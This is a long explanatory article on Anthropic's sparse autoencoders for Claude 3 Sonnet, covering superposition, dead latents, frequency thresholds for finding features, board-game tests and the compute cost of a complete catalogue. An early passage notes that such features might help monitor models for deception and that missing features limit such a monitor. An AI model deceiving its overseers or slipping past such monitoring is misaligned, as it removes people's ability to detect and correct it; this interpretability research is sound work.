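# Missing features and compute costs in Anthropic's sparse autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet

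## What Anthropic trained and what it said was missing

Claude 3 Sonnet is a large language model, a neural network that produces text by predicting what comes next. The AI company Anthropic released it in March 2024. That May, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reported breaking the activity in one of the model's layers into millions of components. Many of these match a concept people can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, immunology or an error in computer code. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a neural network does from its internal parts. In a public summary, Anthropic called the work the first detailed look inside a modern language model in commercial use.

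The same team wrote that its catalogue was far from complete, and that completing it with the same method would take more computation than training the model had. The size of the gap matters because Anthropic hoped that such components might one day help monitor models for dangerous behavior like deception, and a monitor built on them could directly detect only the concepts in the catalogue.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

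A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the state of the computation is a long list of numbers. Claude is a transformer, like most current language models. In a transformer, a running sum called the residual stream carries information from layer to layer. Each layer reads this sum and adds its own output to it. The layers contain neurons, simple units that each compute one number, called an activation.

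Looking at which text activates each neuron in a language model mostly fails to reveal what the model represents. One reason is that neurons can be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An older image-recognition network has a neuron that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Another reason is that a single concept typically involves many neurons at once.

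### Superposition

The leading explanation starts from the idea that each concept has its own direction rather than its own neuron. A layer's state is a list of *n* numbers, which can be treated as a point in *n*-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a particular mixture of neuron activations. A feature is a concept or property that the model represents as such a direction. The further the state extends along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

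A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but if the directions may overlap slightly, the number that fit grows exponentially with *n*. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks learn to use these overlapping directions to represent more features than they have dimensions, and called this superposition.

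Their simplest demonstration trained a network to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

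Neighboring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31. If one feature is active at strength 1, a reading along its neighbor's direction gives about 0.31 even when the neighbor is inactive. If both are active at strength 1, each reading is about 1.31. Features two corners apart interfere negatively, at about −0.81, and the network can remove that error with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The positive errors remain, but when features are sparse, meaning rarely active, these errors do little damage, and the network does better with five slightly noisy features than with two clean ones.

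The exponential count makes a complete catalogue of features harder to compile. A layer's width sets no useful upper limit on the number of features it holds, so researchers can't determine the total from the architecture.

Superposition is well established in toy networks and much less so in large ones. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove it. A network could store its features at right angles and still have polysemantic neurons if the feature directions do not line up with the neurons. Bricken and colleagues describe another way neurons can become polysemantic without superposition. In their example, a neuron that is either on or off must represent four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction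 loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favors the polysemantic neuron. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each mechanism contributes in a trained model.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a model packs many features into fewer dimensions, an interpreter has to separate them. In general this is impossible, because many different combinations of feature values produce the same list of activations. It becomes feasible if only a few features are active at a time, because few of those combinations are that sparse. Dictionary learning, the standard family of methods for this problem, looks for a large set of directions such that each observed list of activations is approximately a sum of a few of them.

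Anthropic used a simple method, the sparse autoencoder, which is a small two-layer network trained to reconstruct a model's internal state from a few active units out of a very large set. Bricken and colleagues preferred it to more powerful algorithms partly because it scales to very large datasets. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features the model itself cannot access.

Let **x** be the residual stream's activity at one token, a vector of *D* numbers. The team first rescaled all such vectors by a single constant, so that their average squared length is *D*. The first layer of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes an activation for each of *F* units:

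$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + b_i\right)$$

Here *i* runs from 1 to *F*, $\mathbf{w}_i$ is a list of *D* learned weights for unit *i*, and $b_i$ is a learned offset. The ReLU sets the unit to zero unless the weighted sum is positive. The second layer, the decoder, then builds an approximation of the original vector:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{c}$$

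Each $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a learned vector of *D* numbers, the direction that belongs to unit *i*, and $\mathbf{c}$ is a learned constant vector. Training adjusts all the weights and offsets to minimize the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\,\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert\mathbf{v}_i\rVert_2\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}$ denotes the average over the training data and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the ordinary length of a vector. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is an L1 penalty, which charges for the total amount of activation, and the number λ sets how heavily it counts. Templeton and colleagues used λ = 5. The penalty includes the length of each decoder vector because the autoencoder could otherwise evade it, by making the activations tiny and the decoder vectors correspondingly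 long.

Here, "latents" are the learned units and a "dictionary" is the full set of them. Anthropic's paper also calls the units "features", which makes it easy to confuse what the dictionary contains with what the model represents, and these may differ. According to Shi and colleagues, a wider dictionary supplies more candidate directions, but someone still has to show that the model uses them.

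The loss rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction, which Templeton and colleagues acknowledged is only a proxy for interpretability. They had no ground truth to compare with and no principled way to balance accuracy against sparsity. Because the L1 penalty is higher for larger activations, the autoencoder also systematically underestimates them, an effect known as shrinkage. The team believed that shrinkage significantly harmed their results, regardless of how many features they had found.

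### The three dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues tried the method in 2023 on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in the part they studied. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents. It was still unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model. For Sonnet, the team trained three much larger dictionaries, all on the residual stream at the model's middle layer. The residual stream is smaller than the neuron layers that feed it, so training on it takes less compute, and the team expected the middle of the model to hold interesting abstract concepts.

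| Latents | Dead | Alive (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million |

In each of the three dictionaries, an average of fewer than 300 latents were active per token. For the largest, that is less than 0.003% of its living latents. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity. That figure measures how well a dictionary reconstructs activity, not the share of concepts it found. Common and strong signals account for most of the variance, so a dictionary could score well and still lack many rare concepts.

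Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it never activated over a sample of 10 million tokens. A dead latent takes up memory and computation during training but, judging by this test, represents nothing. The problem grew quickly with dictionary size. The largest dictionary has eight times as many latents as the middle one, but only about 4.3 times as many living ones. The problem seems to have been new, since the team had reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) for April that less than 1% of latents were dead at the end of its runs. It had therefore left out the usual techniques for reviving dead latents, and it trained the Sonnet dictionaries the same way. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of dead latents.

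The cutoff of 10 million tokens is also somewhat arbitrary. A latent that works properly but fires only once in 100 million tokens would have roughly a 90% chance of staying silent throughout the sample and being counted as dead. Some of the 22 million dead latents could be of this kind, though the published figures don't show how many.

Reported counts of living latents in the largest dictionary differ slightly. Templeton and colleagues gave about 12 million, which agrees with the calculation above. Two months later Chris Olah, a co-author of the paper, wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for July 2024 that the autoencoder had "resolved 13 million features". Olah did not explain the difference, which is too small to affect any argument about coverage. The dictionary's nominal size of 34 million would be a misleading count, because almost two thirds of those latents are dead.

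The live latents are impressive. One in the largest dictionary responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Russian, Greek and several other languages, and to pictures of it, although the team trained the dictionary on text alone. When the researchers set this latent to ten times its normal maximum, Sonnet began describing itself as the bridge. Such experiments are good evidence that at least some latents correspond to something the model uses.

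The latents also do not simply duplicate individual neurons. For a random subset of latents in the smallest dictionary, the team searched all the earlier layers for the neuron most correlated with each latent. For 82% of these latents, the best match had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

In larger dictionaries, some broad latents were replaced by several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. A single San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Larger dictionaries also added new concepts, such as a group of earthquake latents that appeared in the two larger dictionaries but had no counterpart in the same neighborhood of the smallest. A simple count of latents therefore doesn't distinguish new concepts from subdivisions of existing ones.

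### The admissions

In the limitations section of their paper, Templeton and colleagues wrote that they did not believe they had found "anywhere near" all the features in Sonnet, even in the one layer they studied. They thought it "quite likely that we're orders of magnitude short". Taken literally, the plural "orders" means that the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary. One piece of evidence was that Sonnet could list every London borough, but the team could find latents for only about 60% of them.

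"We don't have an estimate of how many features there are," the researchers wrote, and they added that they did not know how they would recognize a complete set. This is compatible with their claim to be orders of magnitude short if the shortfall is read as a lower bound. Evidence that many known concepts are missing can show that a set of features is far too small without showing how large it should be.

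Anthropic's researchers wrote that a full set of features in all layers would need "much more compute than the total compute needed to train the underlying models", because rarer concepts need both larger dictionaries and more training data. They called this untenable and said that the field must find significantly more efficient algorithms. Their claim therefore applies to the method as it stood in 2024 and leaves open how much compute a better method would need.

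Anthropic made the same points more bluntly in its public summary. The features it had found were "a small subset of all the concepts learned by the model during training". Finding a full set with current techniques would be "cost-prohibitive", because the computation would "vastly exceed" what it took to train the model.

The paper's compute estimate covers every layer, while the dictionaries covered only one, so part of the estimate is the same job repeated for each layer. The summary's sentence about compute does not mention layers, and it replaces "much more" with "vastly". Neither text gives a figure. Anthropic also withheld the size of Sonnet and left the units off certain plots, for what it described as safety and competitive reasons. Outsiders therefore cannot reproduce the comparison from the published numbers and have to reconstruct it from assumptions or from other models.

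"Scaling Monosemanticity" says the researchers did not know how they would tell that they had all the features, then adds "(if that's even the right frame!)". It does not elaborate there, but their work elsewhere gives reasons for the doubt, including feature splitting. If every larger dictionary divides broad latents into narrower ones, there may be no natural size at which the process ends.

Counting all the features is also difficult because some may not be single directions. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that some language models represent days of the week and months as points on a circle, although this interpretation is contested. Olah discussed such cases in the July 2024 update and observed that counting each direction within a multidimensional feature as a separate feature would give infinitely many. Bricken and colleagues had earlier left open whether models are really composed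 of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact.

The dictionary is clearly incomplete, even if the total number of features is unclear, because the model can discuss a borough for which the dictionary has no latent. But a statement like "the dictionary has found 1% of the features" may have no definite meaning. Measuring how many concepts on a named list the dictionary covers is more modest but more reliable.

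The team also described gaps that a larger dictionary at the same layer would not close. They suspected that models spread some features over several layers, and they considered this a very fundamental problem. The residual stream sums the contributions of all earlier layers, but an autoencoder at the middle layer still cannot properly capture a feature that later layers partly represent. The training text also included none of the human–assistant dialogue that Sonnet handles in use, which the team considered a superficial problem. Some latents responded to such dialogue anyway, but a sample closer to actual use might well have produced a different dictionary.

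### How the caveat was reported

Press coverage focused on the Golden Gate Bridge, but several outlets reported the caveat. A short "Yes, but" passage in Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) describes the research as expensive and the millions of features as a fraction of the whole. It quotes the paper's sentence about having no estimate, including the parenthesis. It also says that getting all the features "might require" more computing power than training the model, which is more cautious than Anthropic's own wording. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI interpretability research shines a light into the black box* reproduced the public summary's sentence about cost in full.

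VentureBeat's *Anthropic tricked Claude into thinking it was the Golden Gate Bridge* reported the caveat less accurately. It compared the millions of features identified with the "relative billions" in today's largest models, but gave no source for the billions. The figure may turn out to be about right, but it was not a finding by the researchers, who had written that they had no estimate.

In May 2026, two years after the original publication, Templeton and colleagues posted the paper to arXiv. The abstract of that version lists two significant limitations, an incomplete set of features and a lack of rigorous methods for evaluating whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations. The arXiv version still includes the paragraph on compute and its parenthesis.

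## Tests with named concepts

Researchers cannot count a model's features, but they can choose concepts that the model knows and look for each one in the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues did this for the boroughs of London and then, more systematically, for several hundred chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. The second study produced the paper's main quantitative result on coverage, which relates how often a concept appears in text to how many living latents a dictionary needs before one represents it.

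### The completeness test

The procedure handles one concept at a time.

1. The researchers gave Sonnet a short prompt naming the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which latents activated on the final token.
2. They took the five latents with the highest activations and had Sonnet write an explanation of what each one responds to.
3. A human rater read the five explanations and judged whether any of them specifically named the concept, or some subset of it, as the most important part of what the latent detects.

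The paper uses Richard Feynman to show where the third step draws the line between passing and failing. An explanation that mentioned mid-20th century physicists "such as Richard Feynman" would fail, because Feynman is only an example of the group. With "especially" in place of "such as", it would barely pass. Most cases were clearer than this, according to the paper, but a borderline result can depend on one word in a machine-written description.

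The phrase "some subset" makes the test lenient, since a latent that responded only to Feynman's lectures would count as coverage of Feynman. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) presents evidence that larger dictionaries may learn narrower, composed concepts to improve sparsity, rather than just adding concepts that smaller dictionaries lack. Such narrow latents would still pass Anthropic's test, so we can't tell from a rising score whether the larger dictionary has a latent for the whole concept.

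The test is strict in another respect, because nearly 300 latents may be active on a token and the rater saw explanations of only the five strongest. The strongest latents are not always the most informative. In a separate experiment, Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet a passage in which John asks to be left alone, and asked it to complete "John feels". A latent for sadness was one of the two that contributed most to the answer "sad", but its average activation was lower than that of latents for surface wording, such as the "be" in "want to be". A latent dedicated to a borough or a vegetable could likewise rank sixth on the final token, and the concept would then be recorded as missing.

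These two biases work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either, so the percentages are rough. The comparison between dictionaries is more trustworthy because the same procedure applied to all three.

### The London boroughs

The largest dictionary had latents for 60% of London's 32 boroughs, or about 19, leaving about 13 without one. Sonnet could list all 32 and name tens of streets in many of them.

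The case is persuasive because it rules out the simplest explanation for a missing latent, that the model doesn't know the concept. Templeton and colleagues also found that coverage increased with dictionary size, and suggested that still larger dictionaries might contain more of the missing features. If the model also has features for individual streets, the dictionaries probably miss a much larger share of them, because most streets appear in text less often than their boroughs.

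However, Sonnet's ability to list the boroughs does not prove that each one has its own direction in the middle layer, where the team looked. Sonnet might represent some boroughs there as combinations of more general features, or assemble their names only in later layers. About 13 boroughs are missing from the dictionary, but the test does not establish whether a better dictionary would find a feature for each of them.

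### The frequency threshold

To learn why some concepts have latents and others don't, the team compared coverage with how often each concept's name appears in the dictionaries' training data. They chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They favored concepts with unambiguous, single-word names and made sure the frequencies of these names varied widely. They estimated each frequency by searching a sample of similar data for the name with a space on either side.

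The dictionaries almost always had a latent for elements that appear often in this data and had none for elements that are rare or absent. The other categories followed the same pattern, with roughly the same threshold frequency. Larger dictionaries included rarer concepts.

Templeton and colleagues then plotted the probability that a concept has a latent against the logarithm of its frequency. Each dictionary produced an S-shaped curve, close to 0 for very rare concepts and close to 1 for common ones. When the team multiplied the frequencies by each dictionary's number of living latents, the three curves approximately coincided. If *f* is a concept's frequency per token and *N* is the number of living latents, the finding amounts to

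$$P(\text{the concept has a latent}) \approx S\big(\log(fN)\big)$$

where *S* is one S-shaped function for all three dictionaries. A concept twice as rare therefore needs about twice as many living latents for the same chance of inclusion.

The curve passes 50% at a frequency slightly below 1/*N*. The following values of 1/*N* come from the dictionary sizes and the rounded shares of dead latents.

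| Latents | Living latents (*N*) | 1/*N*, in mentions per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 1.03 million | about 970 |
| 4,194,304 | about 2.73 million | about 370 |
| 33,554,432 | about 11.7 million | about 85 |

At the last of these frequencies, a name appears once in about 12 million tokens, or roughly a hundred novels. The number of latents grows 32-fold from the smallest dictionary to the largest, but the threshold falls only about 11-fold because so many of the additional latents are dead.

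These numbers are approximate. The search matched a name only between two spaces, so it missed plurals, translations, and mentions followed by a comma or period. Since at least some latents respond to a concept in many languages, the concept's true frequency is often higher than the count. The search also overcounted words such as "lead", because including the verb makes the metal look far more common than it is. The team acknowledged this problem. Correcting the missed mentions alone would move the 50% point to a higher frequency, perhaps above 1/*N*. Errors that affect all names about equally would not change the agreement between the three curves.

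The count of living latents is also least certain near the largest dictionary's threshold. A concept mentioned 85 times per billion tokens would appear an average of 0.85 times in the 10 million tokens the team used to identify dead latents. If its latent activated only on those mentions, and they occurred independently, the latent would have about a 43% chance of being counted as dead. Many latents probably activate more often than the name appears, so the real effect is likely smaller. But the threshold depends on *N*, which may still leave out some latents for rare concepts.

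Testing only single-word names also limits the result. Copper and turnips are easy to search for, but sarcasm or a hidden motive can appear in a text that never names it. Frequency presumably matters for these concepts too, but counting their names can't establish how common they must be to get a feature. All four categories consist of concrete nouns, so their agreement is only modest evidence about more abstract concepts.

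### Zipf's law

In a footnote, Templeton and colleagues speculated that their result may be connected to Zipf's law, the observation that in many collections the *n*th most common item is about 1/*n* times as frequent as the most common one. If the law holds for features, the millionth most common feature is about a tenth as frequent as the hundred-thousandth.

The connection takes one more assumption. Suppose that a dictionary assigns its *N* living latents to the *N* most common features. If the most common feature has frequency $f_1$, the rarest feature with a latent then has frequency

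$$f_N \approx \frac{f_1}{N}$$

so doubling the number of living latents halves the threshold, as the team observed. The argument explains how the threshold changes with *N* but not its level. The value $f_1/N$ is close to 1/*N* only if the most common feature is present on nearly every token, and Zipf's law doesn't imply that. The smooth curve also shows that dictionaries do not choose strictly by frequency, since some concepts below the threshold have latents and some above it lack them.

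Anthropic's rule can fail when feature frequencies are distributed differently. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial data from 16,384 known features, the rarest of which has a nominal frequency of 1 in 2,000 samples. They recommend testing dictionaries of 4,096 latents on it. Every feature is then more common than 1/*N*, so the rule would give each a better than even chance of having its own latent. That would require more than 8,192 latents, more than twice as many as the dictionary has. Frequencies in this benchmark fall with the square root of rank, more slowly than under the usual form of Zipf's law. The 1/*N* threshold was found using Sonnet's dictionaries and their training text, so it can't be assumed to hold for other data.

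Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a more formal account of why common features come first. They assume that a model's representations are sums of a few features from a large fixed set, which they call atoms. Let $p_i$ be the probability that atom *i* is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these probabilities over all atoms except the *m* most common. They proved that, under certain conditions, a good dictionary with *m* latents recovers every atom for which

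$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where *C* is a constant that does not depend on *m*. The conditions include a suitable number of active latents and enough examples in which any two atoms occur separately. Intuitively, the dictionary has to leave out some atoms, and an atom is safe if it is common enough compared with the total of those that don't fit. As the dictionary grows, that total shrinks and the guarantee reaches further down the list.

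The guarantee is much weaker than Anthropic's observation. If the frequency of the *i*th atom is proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, with α greater than 1, the theorem guarantees a number of atoms that grows like $m^{1-1/\alpha}$. For α = 2 this is the square root of *m*, so a dictionary 100 times larger raises the guaranteed number only tenfold. Zipf's law corresponds to α = 1, where the exponent falls to zero and the theorem guarantees no growth. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger fraction of the atoms than the theorem guarantees, and they believe a stronger result is possible. So far, the theory supports the order in which dictionaries find features, but the threshold has not been derived from it.

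### Tests on other models

Nobody appears to have published a study that directly repeats Anthropic's frequency test on an open language model. The experiments in the same study are the closest recent counterpart. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers instead of predicting its next token. They then looked for latents that match labeled concepts at several levels of generality, using geography, biological species and the first letters of a text.

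Their procedure needs no written explanations. For each label, they selected the latent and activation cutoff that best identified it in one part of the data, then scored that choice on a separate part. The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of the latent's activations that are correct) with recall (the share of the labeled examples it catches). A score of 1 means both are perfect. Average scores generally improved with dictionary size, and the highest averages at every level of all three hierarchies came from dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

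This result, on a different kind of model, agrees in direction with Anthropic's. It does not reproduce the threshold, because the study did not plot coverage against the frequency of each name. The larger dictionaries also had more active latents per text, 128 at the two largest sizes compared with 32 at the smallest, so size alone may not explain the improvement.

A latent named for a concept can miss many examples of it. In one of the letter tests, the latent that best matched an initial "a" in a dictionary of 512 latents caught 96% of the examples beginning with "ab". In the dictionary of 2,048 latents, the best match caught only 24% of them, because a separate latent responded to most of the "ab" cases instead. Someone who looked at the strongest examples of the best match might still describe it as detecting an initial "a". The match with the broad concept recovered in larger dictionaries.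 Peng and colleagues report that the temporary loss disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use as many active latents as the largest ones.

Anthropic's completeness test would probably not detect such gaps, because it checks what a latent mainly responds to and uses only one prompt per concept. Templeton and colleagues reported that they had trouble measuring sensitivity, meaning how reliably a latent activates on text that fits its description. As a basic check, they confirmed that the Golden Gate Bridge latent activated strongly on the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in various languages. They did not do the same for hundreds of concepts, so "covered" in their results means only that a specific latent exists, and it may not activate on every mention of the concept.

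A larger dictionary is also more likely to contain a latent that fits a label by chance. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) documents this for image models, where matching scores rose with dictionary size even for untrained autoencoders. Scoring the chosen latent on separate data, as Peng and colleagues did, removes much of this advantage. Anthropic's restriction to five latents also helps, because it keeps the number of candidates the same in all three dictionaries.

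The bird photographs in the image study are labeled for parts and colors. Very few of the birds have purple underparts, and the trained autoencoder had no dedicated latent for this rare concept. The study attributes the gap to a lack of training examples.

### The dictionary's data and the model's data

A rare concept may lack a latent because the autoencoder saw too few examples of it, but the language model may also have seen too few to form a clear feature. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot separate these explanations, because the dictionaries' training text was very similar to Sonnet's, so a name that is rare in one is rare in the other. Their check that Sonnet can list the boroughs helps separate the explanations in that case, but they reported no similar check for the four categories.

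If features are missing mainly because of the autoencoder's training data, researchers could add text about the concepts they care about to that data, without changing the model. This would help less if the cause is the model's own training, because the model might represent little about those concepts.

Artificial data can separate the two, because an experimenter can create activations without training a language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 known features in a 100-dimensional space. In one version, the most common feature appeared in about 1 in 16 samples and the rarest in about 1 in 300,000. A feature's strength when active did not depend on its frequency, so rare features were as clear as common ones when they appeared. The researchers then trained four sparse autoencoder designs, each with exactly 3,200 latents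 and the correct average number of active latents.

All four designs explained about 71% of the variance and found almost exclusively the most frequent features. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, while TopK, which allows a fixed number of active latents per sample, recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore miss a feature just because it is rare in the autoencoder's own data, even when the dictionary nominally has room for every feature.

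The results of Korznikov and colleagues also provide a check on Anthropic's threshold. Assuming all 3,200 latents were alive, 1/*N* is about 1 in 3,200, and about 54% of the features in the experiment were more common than that. TopK came reasonably close to this figure and the other three methods fell far short, so the threshold evidently depends on the training method as well as the number of latents.

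Sparse autoencoders can also miss features for reasons other than frequency. When Korznikov and colleagues gave all 3,200 features the same frequency, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three designs recovered almost none. BatchTopK, for example, closely matched only 3. The features shared a 100-dimensional space, which is 32 features per dimension, and it is hard to know how closely such crowding resembles that in a language model.

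*Position* (2025), which argues that researchers should prioritize features found consistently across training runs, describes a dictionary that is too small for its data. The artificial data had 800 features in ten groups, with frequencies that followed Zipf's law, and the dictionary had only 80 latents. How well the dictionary recovered a group depended on the group's frequency. Anthropic believed that Sonnet, similarly, had far more features than the autoencoders had latents.

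There is also some evidence from real models. Peng and colleagues kept each embedding model fixed and trained dictionaries on different collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia data and one without it. Depending on the pair of collections, 26–59% of the latent directions in one dictionary had a close match in the other. Directions prevalent in both collections were more likely to match. The model was the same each time, so its training cannot explain this pattern. Random variation between training runs probably accounts for some of the mismatches, but it would not by itself make features common in both collections more likely to match.

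Together, these experiments make it likely that frequency in the dictionary's data substantially affected Sonnet's results. They don't rule out an effect from the model's own data. A language model may well represent a word poorly if it has seen it only a handful of times, and then both explanations would apply to the same missing latent.

### Concepts that several latents represent together

Templeton and colleagues pointed out that the reconstructed activity can contain information about a concept even if the concept has no latent of its own, because the model can combine several related latents to refer to it. In their example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City.

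A combination of general properties can represent many specific things without a latent for each, but it is less precise. Buffalo is arguably another large non-capital city in New York state, so the two latents in the example might not distinguish it from New York City without a third. A researcher who wants to find every reference to New York City also has to know which combination to look for, whereas a dedicated latent would have a single explanation.

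The completeness test would count New York City as missing in this situation, since neither explanation names it. Low coverage can therefore occur because the dictionary has lost the information or because the information is spread over several latents. The London result does not distinguish between these causes. Doing so requires a setting in which researchers know the correct answer for every input.

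### Board games

Othello-GPT is a small transformer that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. Its training data included no boards, yet its internal activity represents the position of the pieces simply enough that a linear probe, a weighted sum trained on labeled examples, can read the contents of each square. The contents of the squares are therefore natural candidates for features that a sparse autoencoder should find.

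An early test, in 2024, found few latents that matched the state of an Othello board. Each of the 64 squares can be empty, hold the current player's piece or hold the opponent's, which gives 192 combinations of square and contents. On a version of the model trained for the experiment, linear probes identified 180 of these with a score above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Individual latents from a dictionary of 1,024 met the same standard for only 9 of the 180. All nine were for empty squares, which are easier to detect than whose piece is on a square because pieces change color during play.

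The setup caused part of the failure. Moving to an earlier layer and giving the encoder and decoder separate weights raised the count from 9 to 33, or from 5% to 18%. The game model was also weak, with a 5% error rate in predicting legal moves compared with 0.01% for the original Othello-GPT, and the dictionary was only twice as wide as the activity it described. Some of the other latents had a clear meaning in the game. One responded when five neighboring squares in a column were all white. This suggests the dictionary had divided the board into patterns instead of single squares, so it would score poorly on a test for single squares only.

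Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, tested this possibility on a much larger scale. They trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders on the original Othello-GPT and more than 500 on a similar chess model. The properties they looked for included whether each type of piece was on each square, which gives 128 properties for Othello and 768 for chess.

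Their first measure, which they call coverage, looks for the best single latent for each property:

$$\text{Cov} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\;\max_{i,\,t}\;F_1(i,t;g)$$

Here *G* is the list of properties, *i* is a latent, and *t* is the activation level above which the latent counts as on. In practice, the researchers used one value of *t* for the whole list and reported the best result. The measure is an average F1 score, so a value of 0.5 does not mean that half of the properties have a latent.

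Their second measure, board reconstruction, can use several latents to predict each property. For each property, the researchers first found all the latents that were right at least 95% of the time when active. They then predicted that the property held whenever at least one of those latents was active, and scored the resulting board on games they had not used to select the latents. A latent for a common arrangement of pieces can help because it is reliable evidence for each piece in the arrangement, even though it misses many other positions containing that piece.

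The best results that Karvonen and colleagues obtained for pieces on squares were as follows.

| Game and measure | Dictionary, untrained game model | Dictionary, trained game model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

For Othello, single latents had a coverage of only 0.52, about half the probes' score, but groups of latents recovered the board almost as well as the probes did. The dictionary therefore still contained most of the information that the single-latent measure missed. For chess, groups of latents fell further short of the probes, and Karvonen and colleagues concluded that the dictionaries do not capture all the information in the model's activity. The scores for the untrained models show that some agreement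 is possible even when a game model has learned nothing, so the coverage of 0.52 is weaker evidence than it seems that the latents capture what the Othello model learned.

Doubling the dictionary from 4,096 to 8,192 latents improved both measures, although the usual reconstruction and sparsity scores were nearly the same for both sizes. This supports testing with named concepts, which can reveal progress that the training objective does not. The method still depends on which concepts the researchers list, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge.

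The result makes the London boroughs seem less conclusive as evidence of lost information, because some of the missing boroughs could be recoverable from several latents, just as squares are in Othello. But in the Othello test, any one of several latents is enough to identify a piece, while in the New York example both latents have to be active. The Othello researchers also used correct labels for every square to find the right latents. Someone searching Sonnet's dictionary for a concept they had not thought of would have no such labels.

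Othello also differs from language in how many features are active at once. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that latents in an Othello model are far more densely active than those in language models, especially in the middle layers, because a board position takes many features to describe. Every Othello position gives information about all 64 squares, while a borough may appear only once in millions of tokens. The board games therefore test how a dictionary divides up familiar information but provide little evidence about whether it learns rare concepts.

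## Estimating the missing features and the cost of finding them

The frequency threshold can be used to estimate how large a dictionary would have to be. Templeton and colleagues concluded that finding a latent specific to a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, or about once in eight thousand novels, would take a dictionary with on the order of a billion living latents, while their largest had about 12 million.

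This is a long extrapolation, since the three Sonnet dictionaries span only an 11-fold range of living latents and a billion is 85 times the number in the largest. The rule also can't give the total number of features without knowing how rare the model's rarest features are, because it only estimates the dictionary size needed to find a concept of a given rarity.

A billion is an arbitrary cutoff too. If a model's training text ran to 15 trillion tokens, a one-in-a-billion concept would appear in it 15,000 times, which is plenty for a model to learn from. A concept that appeared only 100 times would have a frequency of one in 150 billion, and by the same rule, finding it would take 150 billion living latents. The model might have learned that concept too, though perhaps not as a separate feature.

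### Coffee shops and dark matter

In Anthropic's July 2024 update, Olah estimated the total another way, from Claude's knowledge of one city. The largest dictionary had latents for some of San Francisco's neighborhoods. Claude's knowledge also covers small coffee shops there, and it can answer questions about which streets intersect. Olah presumed that each neighborhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks, which suggested "at least two orders of magnitude more features", and probably more. Multiplying the 13 million features that Olah counted by 100 gives 1.3 billion.

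The argument assumes that the dictionary is about as incomplete for chemistry or law as it is for San Francisco geography. It also assumes that each piece of the model's knowledge has its own feature. That is doubtful for street corners, which a model could represent by combining the features for two streets. It is more plausible for a coffee shop, whose name and reputation are harder to represent by combining more general features.

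Olah gave two more hints that very rare features exist. Claude knows who Chris Olah is, but the team was far from extracting a feature for him. Models may also have features for passages they have memorized, and there could be many of these, each extremely rare.

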